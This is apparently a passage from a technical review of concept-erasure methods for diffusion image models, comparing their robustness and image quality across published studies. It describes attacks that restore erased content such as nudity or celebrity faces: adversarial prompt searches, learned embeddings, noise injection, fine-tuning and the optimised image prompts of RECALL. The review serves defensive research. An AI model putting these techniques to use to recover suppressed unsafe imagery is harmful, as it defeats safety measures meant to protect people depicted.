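When Zhang and colleagues trained the denoiser with the retention term, FID recovered to 19.88, but the attack success rate went back up to 64.79%, not far below that of ordinary ESD. Training the text encoder instead gave an attack success rate of 21.13% and an FID of 19.34.

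AdvUnlearn edits the text encoder because it has fewer parameters, converges faster and, according to earlier work, has much of the control over image content. Developers can also reuse an edited encoder in related models without more training. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the reused encoder lowered the attack success rate from 95.74% to 16.20%. It helped much less in two models that users had adapted from Stable Diffusion, where the rate fell from 83.10% to 42.96% for Protogen and from 90.14% to 61.27% for DreamShaper.

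Editing the text encoder also has an advantage against typed attacks, because every typed prompt passes through it. But this version of AdvUnlearn leaves the denoiser unchanged, so anyone who has the weights can restore the concept by putting the public, unedited encoder back. It is therefore a case of avoidance, and it makes most sense for a service that keeps its weights private.

### Results against other methods

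Zhang and colleagues ran UnlearnDiffAtk's search against the edited models themselves, using the original benchmark's settings. The table shows their results for nudity. EraseDiff is a fine-tuning method that, like ScissorHands, is meant to remove the influence of unwanted data.

| Model | Attack success rate | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 100% | 16.70 | 0.311 |
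| Forget-Me-Not | 97.89% | 16.86 | 0.308 |
| SPM | 91.55% | 17.48 | 0.310 |
| UCE | 79.58% | 17.10 | 0.309 |
| ESD | 73.24% | 18.18 | 0.302 |
| AdvUnlearn (text encoder) | 21.13% | 19.34 | 0.290 |
| SalUn | 11.27% | 33.62 | 0.287 |
| ScissorHands | 7.04% | 128.53 | 0.235 |
| EraseDiff | 2.11% | 233.31 | 0.180 |

The more robust methods in this table mostly produce worse images. EraseDiff resists nearly every attack, but it produces much the same picture whatever the prompt. ESD applied to the text encoder without a retention term has an attack success rate of only 3.52%, but its FID is 59.10. AdvUnlearn is robust with far less loss of quality than these methods, although it is still worse than ordinary ESD on both measures of retention.

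The balance between robustness and image quality is better for styles and objects. For Van Gogh's style, the attack succeeded on 2% of prompts against AdvUnlearn and 36% against ESD, and AdvUnlearn had the better FID (16.96 compared with 18.71). For churches, the attack succeeded on 6% of prompts against AdvUnlearn and 60% against ESD. ScissorHands matched AdvUnlearn's 6% on churches, but its FID was 68.02. Zhang and colleagues found that training only the first layer of the text encoder was enough for styles and objects, while robustness on nudity kept improving as they trained more layers.

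### Testing with an attack the training didn't use

A model trained against one attack may learn to resist little else, so testing it with the same attack could overstate its robustness. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues trained AdvUnlearn with P4D's loss but tested it mainly with UnlearnDiffAtk. P4D succeeded on 19.72% of the 142 nudity prompts and UnlearnDiffAtk on 21.13%, a difference of two prompts.

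This check is useful but limited because the two attacks work similarly. Both use the denoiser's error and the model's gradients to choose a few extra tokens. Zhang and colleagues also tried PEZ and PH2P, which construct a whole text prompt from a picture, but these succeeded on only 3.52% and 5.63% of the nudity prompts, so they are too weak to show much about the worst case.

Concept Inversion was a harder test. It succeeded on 39.44% of the prompts for nudity, 28% for Van Gogh's style, 36% for churches and 48% for parachutes. UnlearnDiffAtk had reached 14% for parachutes. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to Concept Inversion's larger search space. The test Beerens and colleagues ran was harder still, because their embeddings skipped the edited text encoder, which Concept Inversion's learned vector has to pass through.

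### Receler, RACE and STEREO

Receler, which predates AdvUnlearn, leaves the original weights unchanged. It inserts small eraser modules at the denoiser's cross-attention layers and alternates between training these modules and learning prompts that bring the concept back. To protect other content, it uses the attention maps to confine the modules' effect to the parts of the image where the concept would appear. AdvUnlearn's retention term uses a list of prompts instead and has no spatial limit.

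RACE (Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure) reduces the computation needed for the inner attack. It looks for a small change to the text embedding that restores the concept at a single noise level, whereas a full generation passes through tens of levels. The developer then trains the denoiser to suppress the concept under that changed embedding. This works to the extent that an embedding found at one noise level also restores the concept at the others. None of the 2026 comparisons discussed below includes RACE.

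STEREO separates the search from the final edit. It first erases the concept, learns a word vector that restores it, and repeats both steps to build a collection of such vectors. It then returns to the original model and erases the concept once against the whole collection, using a harmless anchor prompt to preserve other content. Editing the original model only once should do less damage than keeping all the intermediate edits. STEREO trains against the kind of vectors Concept Inversion uses, so a low score under Concept Inversion would not be independent evidence that STEREO is robust.

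### AEGIS: changing what the model learns instead

These methods focus on which prompts to train against. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *AEGIS* that much of the remaining weakness comes from the target the model learns to produce for those prompts. ESD's target steers away from the direction of a single word. *AEGIS* reports that an ESD edit greatly changed the noise predictions for "nudity" and "naked" but had little effect on those for the related words "sexual", "erotic" and "impure".

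AEGIS replaces the word's direction in ESD's target with that of a learned embedding $c'$. With $c_e$ for the erased prompt, the method adjusts $c'$ to reduce

$$\lVert \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c',t)-\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,c_e,t)\rVert_2^2 + \lVert \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c',t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c_e,t)\rVert_2^2$$

This keeps the original model's prediction for $c'$ close to both models' predictions for the erased prompt. Li and colleagues hypothesize that such an embedding lies near the centre of the group of related words, so steering away from it weakens all of them. Changing the target lowered UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate on nudity from 76.05% to 26.06% for ESD, and from 64.79% to 5.63% for AdvUnlearn applied to the denoiser.

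AEGIS needs no list of prompts for retention. It penalises the distance between the new weights and the original ones, but only when an erasure step would increase it. At full strength, this correction removes exactly the part of the step that increases the distance. The correction starts at zero and grows during training, so that early training prioritises erasure.

| Model, edited against nudity | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | FID | CLIP score |
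|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 87.94% | 73.24% | 69.72% | 18.18 | 0.302 |
| AdvUnlearn (denoiser) | 80.14% | 64.79% | 59.86% | 19.34 | 0.290 |
| Receler | 65.49% | 64.79% | 20.42% | 17.26 | 0.297 |
| STEREO | 45.77% | 14.08% | 7.04% | 18.27 | 0.286 |
| SalUn | 19.86% | 11.27% | 7.04% | 33.62 | 0.287 |
| AEGIS | 12.06% | 8.45% | 3.52% | 17.43 | 0.303 |

Li and colleagues define the attack as a search against the edited model's weights, which implies that they ran new P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk searches for AEGIS. Their UnlearnDiffAtk scores for ESD, SalUn and AdvUnlearn match those in the AdvUnlearn study to two decimal places, so they probably come from there. Ring-A-Bell doesn't use the edited denoiser, so the same prompts can be used for every row.

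Li and colleagues' comparison of AEGIS with AdvUnlearn mixes results from two versions of AdvUnlearn. The attack success rate is for the denoiser version, which they chose because every other method in the table edits the denoiser. But the FID and CLIP score are the ones Zhang and colleagues report for the text-encoder version, whose attack success rate was 21.13%. On nudity, AEGIS's attack success rate is 56 points lower than the denoiser version's, but only 13 points lower than the text-encoder version's.

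AEGIS loses its advantage on the other two concepts. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, it scored 12% on Van Gogh's style and 6% on churches, while the text-encoder version of AdvUnlearn scored 2% and 6%, with a slightly better FID in both cases. P4D did much better against AEGIS, with 36% on Van Gogh and 28% on churches, even though AEGIS trains against P4D's loss. Testing with UnlearnDiffAtk alone would have missed most of these failures. The Van Gogh scores need some caution because Receler's results under these two attacks are identical to ESD's, and two other methods also repeat a neighbouring method's results exactly, which looks like a copying error.

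AEGIS was also less robust on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a different text encoder. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 26.76% of the nudity prompts there, and P4D on 35.92%.

### TEA: making unsafe prompts look like safe ones

In *TEA*, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) also edit only the text encoder, but they don't search for attack prompts during training. They use 50 prompts that describe nudity and pair each with five anchor prompts that describe similar scenes without it. They train a small discriminator network to classify which kind of prompt an embedding came from, and train the text encoder to make it misclassify them. A second loss keeps the embeddings of the anchor prompts close to their original values. Training takes about five seconds, compared with about 15 hours for AdvUnlearn by their measurement.

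They support the design with a bound. Let $R_c$ be the probability that the model produces the concept for a prompt drawn from the unsafe kind, and $R_a$ the same probability for an anchor prompt. Then

$$R_c \le R_a + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}}(D_a,D_c)$$

where $D_a$ and $D_c$ are the distributions of the two kinds of embedding. The term $d_{\mathcal{H}}$ is large if some classifier in a set $\mathcal{H}$ can separate them, and zero if none can. The proof uses the fact that the denoiser is frozen, so each embedding has a fixed probability of producing the concept. Asking whether this probability exceeds a threshold is itself a way to classify embeddings. If no classifier can separate the two kinds, they must exceed every threshold equally often, and their average risks must be equal.

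The bound offers little protection against an attacker. It applies to unsafe prompts drawn at random, whereas an attacker selects unusual ones. It also requires $\mathcal{H}$ to contain classifiers built from the whole denoiser, but the discriminator used in training is a two-layer network that processes one token at a time. This network can fail to detect information about nudity that the encoder still passes to the denoiser.

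Most of the tests reuse prompts from MMA-Diffusion, Ring-A-Bell and P4D. Like AdvUnlearn, DES edits the text encoder, while SAFREE adjusts the prompt's embedding each time the user generates an image.

| Model | MMA-Diffusion | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | FID | CLIP score (×100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unedited | 93.20% | 98.13% | 86.40% | – | 31.45 |
| ESD | 45.60% | 26.17% | 26.10% | 11.96 | 30.55 |
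| AdvUnlearn | 2.10% | 0.93% | 1.10% | 14.37 | 29.17 |
| DES | 1.50% | 0.93% | 1.10% | 14.08 | 30.48 |
| TEA | 1.20% | 0.00% | 2.21% | 13.96 | 30.72 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, unedited | 43.30% | 37.97% | 47.11% | – | 32.25 |
| SAFREE | 23.10% | 26.58% | 25.62% | 9.80 | 31.88 |
| DES | 17.70% | 32.91% | 23.97% | 8.87 | 32.12 |
| TEA | 5.40% | 6.33% | 10.74% | 11.03 | 31.13 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the results for TEA, DES and AdvUnlearn differ by only a few images. AdvUnlearn's scores also show that a fixed set of prompts can be much easier to resist than a new search. P4D's existing prompts succeeded against it 1.10% of the time, whereas a new P4D search in the AdvUnlearn study succeeded 19.72% of the time. The two studies used different source prompts and may have set their detectors differently, but the gap is large. The low scores on existing prompts suggest that AdvUnlearn hasn't merely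 made its gradients useless to an attacker, a failure that has misled researchers on image classifiers. If it had, prompts made without those gradients might well have succeeded more often than the new search.

Stable Diffusion 3.5 is harder to edit with older methods because its denoiser is a transformer and it reads the prompt through three text encoders. TEA clearly did best on it. But prompts from the existing sets succeeded on fewer than half of the attempts even before any edit, so they were a much weaker test than on version 1.4. A search against the edited version 3.5 could find prompts that these sets lack.

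Farashah and colleagues ran their white-box attacks, which have full access to the model, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They report that UnlearnDiffAtk and white-box versions of Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion succeeded least often against TEA on nudity. They also erased ten celebrities at once and attacked the resulting models. GLoCE, one of the methods in this test, adds a small module for each concept that switches on only when it detects the concept.

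| Model, ten celebrities erased | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|
| TEA | 0.8% | 4.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.0% | 6.0% |
| DES | 1.2% | 6.0% |
| GLoCE | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| UCE | 8.4% | 76.0% |
| ESD | 16.0% | 92.0% |

The UnlearnDiffAtk column covers 50 images, so TEA's lead over AdvUnlearn and DES is one image. All three edit the text encoder and are far more robust than the methods that edit the denoiser. TEA's most interesting result is that it matches AdvUnlearn without training on attack prompts, so it can't have been fitted to the test attack.

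Farashah and colleagues also put the encoders they had edited for Stable Diffusion 3.5 into FLUX.1-dev, another developer's image generator, without further training. The average success rate of the existing prompts fell from 66.24% to 24.51%. Some of the remaining successes were pictures of clothed people that NudeNet flagged for bare shoulders or midriffs. NudeNet flagged 67.90% of the images the unedited model generated from the MMA-Diffusion prompts, while LlavaGuard, a model that classifies images as safe or unsafe, flagged only 11.50%.

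### ConceptACP: finding the features to suppress

In *Concept Acupuncturist*, Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) present ConceptACP, which uses a sparse autoencoder to look for the concept inside the denoiser. The autoencoder is a network that rewrites a layer's activity as a small number of active features, each of which ideally stands for one visual idea. They find the features that are much more active for the target concept than for other prompts, and select the cross-attention block where the strongest of them appears. They then reverse these features, record what the block would output, and train the block to give that output by itself, so the finished model no longer needs the autoencoder.

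They compare it with ConceptPrune, which sets neurons linked to the concept to zero, and SAEUron, which suppresses autoencoder features during generation. The tests use SDXL-Turbo, a newer version of Stable Diffusion that needs only one to four denoising steps. For images generated with four steps, the table gives the share in which a classifier found nudity.

| Model | Ordinary prompts | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiffAtk prompts | FID |
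|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo, unedited | 88.40% | 42.00% | 36.61% | – |
| ESD | 74.88% | 38.20% | 30.83% | 59.79 |
| UCE | 69.44% | 36.70% | 30.44% | 36.95 |
| SAEUron | 75.20% | 11.50% | 18.11% | 34.61 |
| ConceptPrune | 28.80% | 6.30% | 1.35% | 45.82 |
| ConceptACP | 2.40% | 16.60% | 5.97% | 39.09 |

Xiahou and colleagues conclude that ConceptPrune and ConceptACP are robust, but the UnlearnDiffAtk column is poor evidence for this. The attack succeeds on the unedited SDXL-Turbo only 36.61% of the time. A search run against that model should succeed almost every time, as it does on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the low rate suggests that they reused prompts made for another model. They note themselves that such prompts transfer poorly between diffusion models.

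The attack prompts for churches were weaker still. They produced a church in 44.32% of the unedited model's images, compared with 99.20% for ordinary prompts. ConceptPrune drew a church in only 15.91% of images from the attack prompts, but it did so in 78.40% of images from ordinary prompts, so it hasn't forgotten churches. ConceptACP did better on ordinary prompts, at 29.60%, but that was also higher than its rate on the attack prompts. The robustness of these models remains largely untested until someone runs an adaptive attack on them.

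### How much retention robustness still costs

AEGIS has the strongest claim to easing the trade-off. On nudity, it has a lower attack success rate and a better FID than STEREO or either version of AdvUnlearn. Its training correction seems to improve both, since removing it raised UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate from 8.45% to 26.24% and FID from 17.43 to 19.84.

Farashah and colleagues make the narrower claim that, among the five methods with an average attack success rate below 5% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, TEA has the best FID and CLIP score. ESD, which is not one of the five, has a better FID, and on Stable Diffusion 3.5 both methods compared with TEA retain more. The trade-off also appears when TEA gives more weight to preservation, which improved FID from 46.50 to 42.63 but raised the success rate of the MMA-Diffusion prompts from 1.20% to 11.20%.

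The same TEA settings have an FID of 46.50 on 1,000 images and 13.96 on 5,000 images, the figure in the table above. FID tends to be higher in small samples. Studies also differ in what they compare the images with. Zhang and colleagues use real photographs, while the TEA and ConceptACP studies appear to use the unedited model's images, since their tables give no scores for unedited models. An FID of 14 for TEA therefore doesn't mean better pictures than an FID of 17 for AEGIS.

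FID and CLIP score on everyday captions can also miss damage close to the erased concept. After Farashah and colleagues erased ten celebrities with TEA, a classifier recognised the celebrities they meant to keep in 82.6% of images, compared with 89.8% for the unedited model. ConceptACP sometimes removes the whole person from images prompted for nudity, though Xiahou and colleagues found that people still appear normally for unrelated prompts. They suggest weaker suppression as a remedy, but this would also weaken the erasure.

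## "When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?": several kinds of test on the same models

Lu and colleagues put seven unlearning methods through the same tests, so the comparison doesn't rely on scores from separate studies. They used each method to make thirteen edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, each with one concept removed: ten objects (such as a church, a golf ball or a French horn) and three styles (Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol).

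Four of the methods are UCE, STEREO and the two variants of ESD. The other three are new here:

- Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse. The developer gives the model pictures of the concept and changes the weights so that the denoising error on them grows.
- Task Vector first trains a copy of the model to draw the concept better, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction, in this case by 1.75 times the difference.
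- RECE makes a closed-form edit like UCE's, computes an embedding that would still bring the concept back, edits that away as well, and repeats.

### What avoidance and removal predict

If an edit only steers the model away from dogs, the model should still be able to generate one in other ways, such as from unusual text, from part of a picture of a dog, or by a different path through the denoising steps. Lu and colleagues also expect the replacement images to vary, because the prompt no longer guides generation towards anything in particular.

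If an edit removes a model's knowledge of dogs, no method should get the model to draw one. The prompt still steers towards dogs, so the model should fairly consistently produce the closest thing it can still draw. The edit should also damage related concepts more.

Even one test that brings the concept back is therefore evidence that the concept wasn't removed, but only if the test doesn't supply the concept itself. Two of the tests give the model part of a picture, so this condition is hard for them to meet.

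The table shows the percentage of images in which a classifier's top guess was the erased object. The last column gives the same measure for objects the model was supposed to keep. The percentages cover only the ten objects because Lu and colleagues scored styles by similarity to a text description.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Textual inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Inpainting | Completion after 5 steps | Completion after 10 steps | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
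|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | – | – | 77.7 | 78.0 | 78.0 | – | – |
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 69.1 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 69.1 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 68.5 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 68.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 66.8 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
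| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 63.8 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 61.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

### Searching for an input

Textual inversion, the technique behind Concept Inversion, used 100 pictures and 3,000 steps per concept. It brought the erased object back in 71.2% of images from UCE models, but in only 0.6% of images from models erased with gradient ascent, the same rate as an ordinary prompt.

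UnlearnDiffAtk, which is limited to real words, did much worse than textual inversion against UCE and ESD. But it did better against gradient ascent (6.5%) and Task Vector (10.3%), so the 0.6% understates how often someone could bring the concept back. Lu and colleagues ran UnlearnDiffAtk on only 30 prompts per concept because it takes so much computation.

The results of the two searches differ most for RECE. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against it 7.2% of the time, close to the rate for gradient ascent, but textual inversion succeeded 58.2% of the time. RECE removes the embeddings that its own procedure finds, and textual inversion, which learns a vector freely, can evidently still find others.

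### Filling in part of a picture

In the inpainting test, the model receives a picture of the erased concept with a square missing from the middle and has to fill it in. Gradient ascent scored 61.7% and the unedited model 77.7%, so even gradient ascent, the most thorough edit, seems to have left the concept largely intact.

However, the classifier judged the whole picture, and the missing square took up only 19% of it (225 × 225 pixels out of 512 × 512). The rest was an untouched picture of the concept, so a church with a blank square in the middle may still look like a church to the classifier. Lu and colleagues don't give the classifier's score for the pictures with the square left empty. Without that baseline, the scores don't show how much of the concept any of the models painted.

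"When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?" also used CLIP to measure how similar the filled-in area alone was to the concept's name. The unedited model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, gradient ascent 24.8, ESD-u 23.9 and STEREO 22.7. By this more relevant measure, ESD-u painted less of the concept than gradient ascent did, the reverse of their order in nearly every other test.

The surrounding picture can also indicate what belongs in the gap. A model edited with Task Vector to remove Van Gogh's style filled a gap in *Starry Night* with a recognisable piece of the painting. It may have retained the style, or it may have continued the surrounding brushstrokes, which a model never trained on his paintings might also do.

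### Finishing an image that the original model began

In partial diffusion completion, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model runs the rest. Lu and colleagues took the idea from *Unlearning or Concealment?* (Sharma, Sarkar and colleagues, 2024). The model edited with STEREO produced the erased object in 3.2% of images when it took over after 5 steps and in 21.2% when it took over after 10. For gradient ascent, the rate rose only from 1.1% to 3.2%.

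The early steps settle much of the layout, so the half-finished image that the edited model receives may already contain the rough shape of a church's tower and roof. Finishing that image takes less knowledge of churches than generating one from scratch. Every edited model continued from the original model's unfinished images, so this can't easily explain the differences between their scores, but it makes each score hard to interpret by itself.

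The UCE result gives some idea of how much the half-finished image contributes. Lu and colleagues set UCE to treat the concept's name like an empty prompt, so an almost unchanged denoiser continued the image with little guidance about what to draw. It still produced the erased object 42.7% of the time when the half-finished image had been through only 5 steps.

A later method shows how much the score also depends on the text. In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) present HiRM, which trains only the first block of the text encoder. It makes the encoder's output for the erased name resemble its output for something else and leaves the denoiser unchanged. When they repeated the 5-step test, HiRM scored 9.4%, even though the denoiser can still draw the erased objects. A low completion score therefore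 doesn't show that a model has lost a concept, because text that steers firmly towards something else can also produce a low score.

### Adding noise during generation

The noise test changes neither the prompt nor the starting point. After each denoising step, it adds fresh random noise to the latent:

$$\tilde{x}_{t-1} = (\tilde{x}_t - \alpha\epsilon_D) + \eta\,\epsilon$$

The bracketed term is the ordinary denoising step, $\epsilon$ is the new noise, and $\eta$ sets its strength. If an edit only steers generation away from a concept the model can still draw, the added noise might bring generation back to that concept.

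For each prompt, Lu and colleagues generated 24 images with different noise settings and kept the one that CLIP rated closest to the concept, so each score is the best of 24 tries.

Much of the effect appears with ordinary amounts of noise. The default sampler in these experiments adds no noise after the start and produces the erased concepts close to 0% of the time. Lu and colleagues also tried two standard samplers that do add some. With these, UCE models produced the concept in about 17% and 18% of images, not far below the 21.9% in the noise test. ESD-x models produced it in about 20% and 21%, and ESD-u models in about 13% and 14%. A user could undo part of these edits by choosing another common sampler. Lu and colleagues don't say whether they also made 24 tries with the standard samplers. If they made only one, the extra tries in the noise test could account for the remaining gap.

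"When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?" also sketches a proof that added noise gives the concept a probability above zero. The proof assumes that the edited model retains weak traces of the concept, so it can't show that any edited model does. A probability above zero can also be too small to matter.

In some individual examples, the noise test got gradient ascent and STEREO models to draw a church when textual inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk had both failed. The low averages for gradient ascent and STEREO therefore aren't evidence that these models can't draw churches.

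### Following the output as the edit gets stronger

The last test examines what the model generates in place of the erased concept. Lu and colleagues generated 25 images per concept at increasing edit strengths, converted them to CLIP embeddings, and measured how far the average embedding had moved from the original concept.

With gradient ascent and Task Vector, the distance grew roughly in proportion to the strength of the edit, and the images often converged on one substitute. With ESD, the distance grew more slowly as the edit got stronger, and the images became varied, like those from an empty prompt. Both patterns match what Lu and colleagues predicted for removal and avoidance.

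But the way each method trains the model could produce the same pattern. ESD builds its training target from the prediction for an empty prompt, so its images should vary regardless of what remains in the weights. A UCE edit that maps "church" to "building" should give consistent buildings even though it leaves the denoiser's other layers untouched. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that avoidance can also produce consistent substitutes, and treat this test as a supplement to the others.

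### Rankings and retention

Gradient ascent, Task Vector and STEREO were the hardest methods to break, with the three lowest classifier scores in every test except UnlearnDiffAtk, where RECE scored lower than Task Vector. STEREO did best under UnlearnDiffAtk and added noise, and gradient ascent did best in the other tests. UCE did worst in both searches and both completion tests, but the two ESD variants did worse than UCE under added noise. Some of these gaps are too small to rely on, since the standard deviations are as high as 3.6 percentage points.

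The three most resistant methods also did the most damage to the models' ability to draw unrelated objects. Models edited with gradient ascent drew these objects recognisably 52.2% of the time, compared with 75.0% for models edited with UCE. The unedited model would probably score about 78%, the rate it reached when finishing its own images.

This damage can explain only a small part of the resistance. Textual inversion brought the erased object back in 71.2% of images against UCE. If gradient ascent had weakened the object only as much as unrelated ones, by about a third, textual inversion should have brought it back in nearly half the images, but it did so in 0.6%. Gradient ascent therefore had an effect specific to the erased object, and of the seven methods it has the strongest evidence of removal.

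A harder objection is that the two groups may differ in how strongly each edit was applied. Lu and colleagues ran ESD for 200 training steps, whereas its developers had used 1,000. They stopped gradient ascent after 60 steps, or 10 for two of the objects, because longer runs ruin the model. A longer ESD run might have resisted more attacks and damaged more concepts, and a shorter gradient ascent run might have done less of both. Testing each method at several strengths would show whether there are two kinds of erasure or the methods differ only in strength.

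HiRM also complicates the trade-off. It scored 81.1% on unrelated concepts, higher than any method in the table, while added noise brought the erased object back in only 7.0% of images. The comparison isn't exact, because Lee and colleagues took the other methods' scores from Lu and colleagues' study, and 81.1% is above even the unedited model's probable score there. Still, HiRM did well on both measures while leaving the whole denoiser intact. Strong results in these tests may come from removing the concept or from avoidance that happens to block the routes tested.

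The unrelated concepts are also an easy test of retention because they are the other items on the list. A model that has lost churches only has to draw things like golf balls and chainsaws. *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) takes up the distinction between avoidance and removal and argues that efforts to erase concepts more deeply have harmed closely related ones. It finds that existing methods can preserve everyday content fairly well, but that preserving Will Smith's likeness while erasing Barack Obama's, for example, remains an unsolved problem.

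### Concepts that return after fine-tuning

None of these tests changes the edited model's weights, but people often fine-tune published models to add a style or improve the images. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) found that this can unintentionally bring erased concepts back. They edited a model to forget 100 celebrities, fine-tuned it on pictures of other celebrities, then prompted it for the erased ones. They did the same with three erased objects (automobiles, ships and birds) and with several kinds of harmful content. The table gives the percentage of images in which a detector found the erased content before and after fine-tuning. SDD is a relative of ESD that trains the model to treat the concept's name like an empty prompt.

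| Method | Celebrities: before | Celebrities: after | Objects: before | Objects: after | Harmful content: before | Harmful content: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 | 95.0 | 19.2 | 99.0 | 54.7 | 84.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 | 96.5 | 0.0 | 35.5 | – | – |
| SalUn | 36.3 | 93.9 | 83.1 | 91.3 | 84.0 | 87.2 |
| ScissorHands | 7.5 | 89.3 | 39.9 | 99.9 | 40.3 | 84.8 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.2 | 99.5 | 31.7 | 87.6 |
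| MACE | 4.2 | 39.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 27.5 | 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 64.9 | 67.0 |

The celebrity results are some of the best evidence that edited models retain concepts they seem to have forgotten. The prompt contained only a name and the fine-tuning pictures showed other people, so the actor's face must still have been in the weights after editing. Tests that use a learned vector or a half-finished image are less conclusive, because those inputs could themselves contain a description of the concept. The fine-tuning evidence is also weaker for objects and harmful content, because related pictures could help a model draw the erased concept, as pictures of lorries could for cars.

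UCE was the easiest method to break with textual inversion, but it is the most stable under fine-tuning here. ScissorHands resisted learned embeddings best in the experiments by Beerens and colleagues, yet ordinary fine-tuning almost completely reversed its erasure of celebrities. So how easily a concept returns after fine-tuning doesn't measure how much of it the model retains. UCE leaves most of the denoiser untouched, so the celebrities' faces are presumably still in the model, and fine-tuning doesn't reconnect them to their names.

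Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that UCE is stable because it maps each name directly to a broader term in the cross-attention layers. Fine-tuning through small adapters brought back none of the erased content, and fine-tuning all the weights brought back a little. In the object experiments, however, fine-tuned models from some methods, including UCE, sometimes drew an erased object when prompted for a different one, such as an automobile for the prompt "a photo of an airplane".

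They also offer a mathematical explanation, based on a simplified linear denoiser with weight matrix $W$. Let $P_{\mathcal{C}}$ project onto the directions that represent the erased concept, and suppose the edit worked perfectly, so that $P_{\mathcal{C}}W = 0$. They derive a lower bound on how strongly fine-tuning pushes the weights back into those directions:

$$\lVert P_{\mathcal{C}}\nabla_W\mathcal{L}_t\rVert_F \ge 2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}$$

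Here $1-\alpha_t$ is the share of noise at step $t$, and $\gamma$ measures the overlap between the erased directions and those that fine-tuning uses. Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that any overlap makes some return of the concept inevitable. But they define $\gamma$ by the smallest overlap of any direction, so a single fine-tuning direction at right angles to the concept makes $\gamma$ zero, and the bound then doesn't guarantee any return.

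The process in the model also differs from the one in the celebrity experiment. If $P_{\mathcal{C}}W = 0$, the weights contain nothing about the concept, and whatever returns has to come from the fine-tuning data. The erased faces weren't in that data, so incomplete erasure is a simpler explanation of their return.

George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) independently found the same effect in *The Illusion of Unlearning*. They fine-tuned edited models on ten other concepts in turn, with 50 images for each. When the erased concept was golf balls, the other concepts ranged from golf clubs to piano keyboards, and they used a classifier to remove any training image that contained a golf ball. According to the paper's supplement, the share of generated images containing golf balls rose from 0% to 54% for ESD-u, from 1% to 11% for UCE and from 0% to 4% for Receler.

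Receler did much worse on nudity, where its rate rose from 0% to 61%. Its adversarial training may give little protection against changes to the weights, but the comparison with golf balls isn't straightforward. The fine-tuning pictures for nudity showed related concepts, and pictures of people in light clothing could teach a model much about how to generate nudity.

### Adversarial image prompts: RECALL

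Stable Diffusion can use a picture as well as text to guide its output. *Image Can Bring Your Memory Back* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this in RECALL, a white-box attack that optimises the picture and leaves the text unchanged.

The attacker needs a reference picture that shows the erased concept. RECALL mixes 25% of it with 75% random noise and encodes the mixture as a latent $z_{\text{adv}}$. It then adjusts this latent to minimise

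$$\lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(z_{\text{ref},t},c,t) - \epsilon_{\theta'}(z_{\text{adv},t},c,t)\rVert_2^2$$

where $z_{\text{ref}}$ is the latent of the reference picture and $c$ the text. The unlearned model should then predict the same noise for the adversarial picture as for the reference. The attack stops as soon as the concept appears and fails if it hasn't appeared after 50 steps, so each prompt gets many tries.

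Liu and colleagues tested ten unlearning methods. On one set of nudity prompts, the average success rate was 24.30% for the text alone, 63.87% for UnlearnDiffAtk, and 80.77% for RECALL. They also ran two of Lu and colleagues' tests, which succeeded 40.28% of the time with added noise and 57.04% with completion.

As with completion, the picture may supply the concept. Adding a picture without optimising it raised the success rate only to 27.74%, which suggests that the optimisation matters. But the optimisation also adds more of the reference, because RECALL periodically replaces 5% of the latent with the reference latent. Twenty such replacements alone would make the latent 64% reference. A better control would keep these replacements and leave out the gradient steps. RECALL's results matter to anyone who publishes weights or offers image-to-image generation, but they are weaker evidence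 of memory than a face that returns after fine-tuning on images of other people.

### Finding out which concept was erased

All these tests start from a known target concept. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, ask whether an outsider can discover what a developer erased. Their method, TRACER, needs the original weights, the edited weights and a list of candidate words, but it generates no images.

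UCE's formula shows why this can work. If a developer erases the concepts in $E$ and the other listed concepts keep their old outputs, the change in each matrix is

$$W - W^{\text{old}} = \Big(\sum_{c_i\in E}(v_i^* - W^{\text{old}}c_i)\,c_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_k c_k c_k^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

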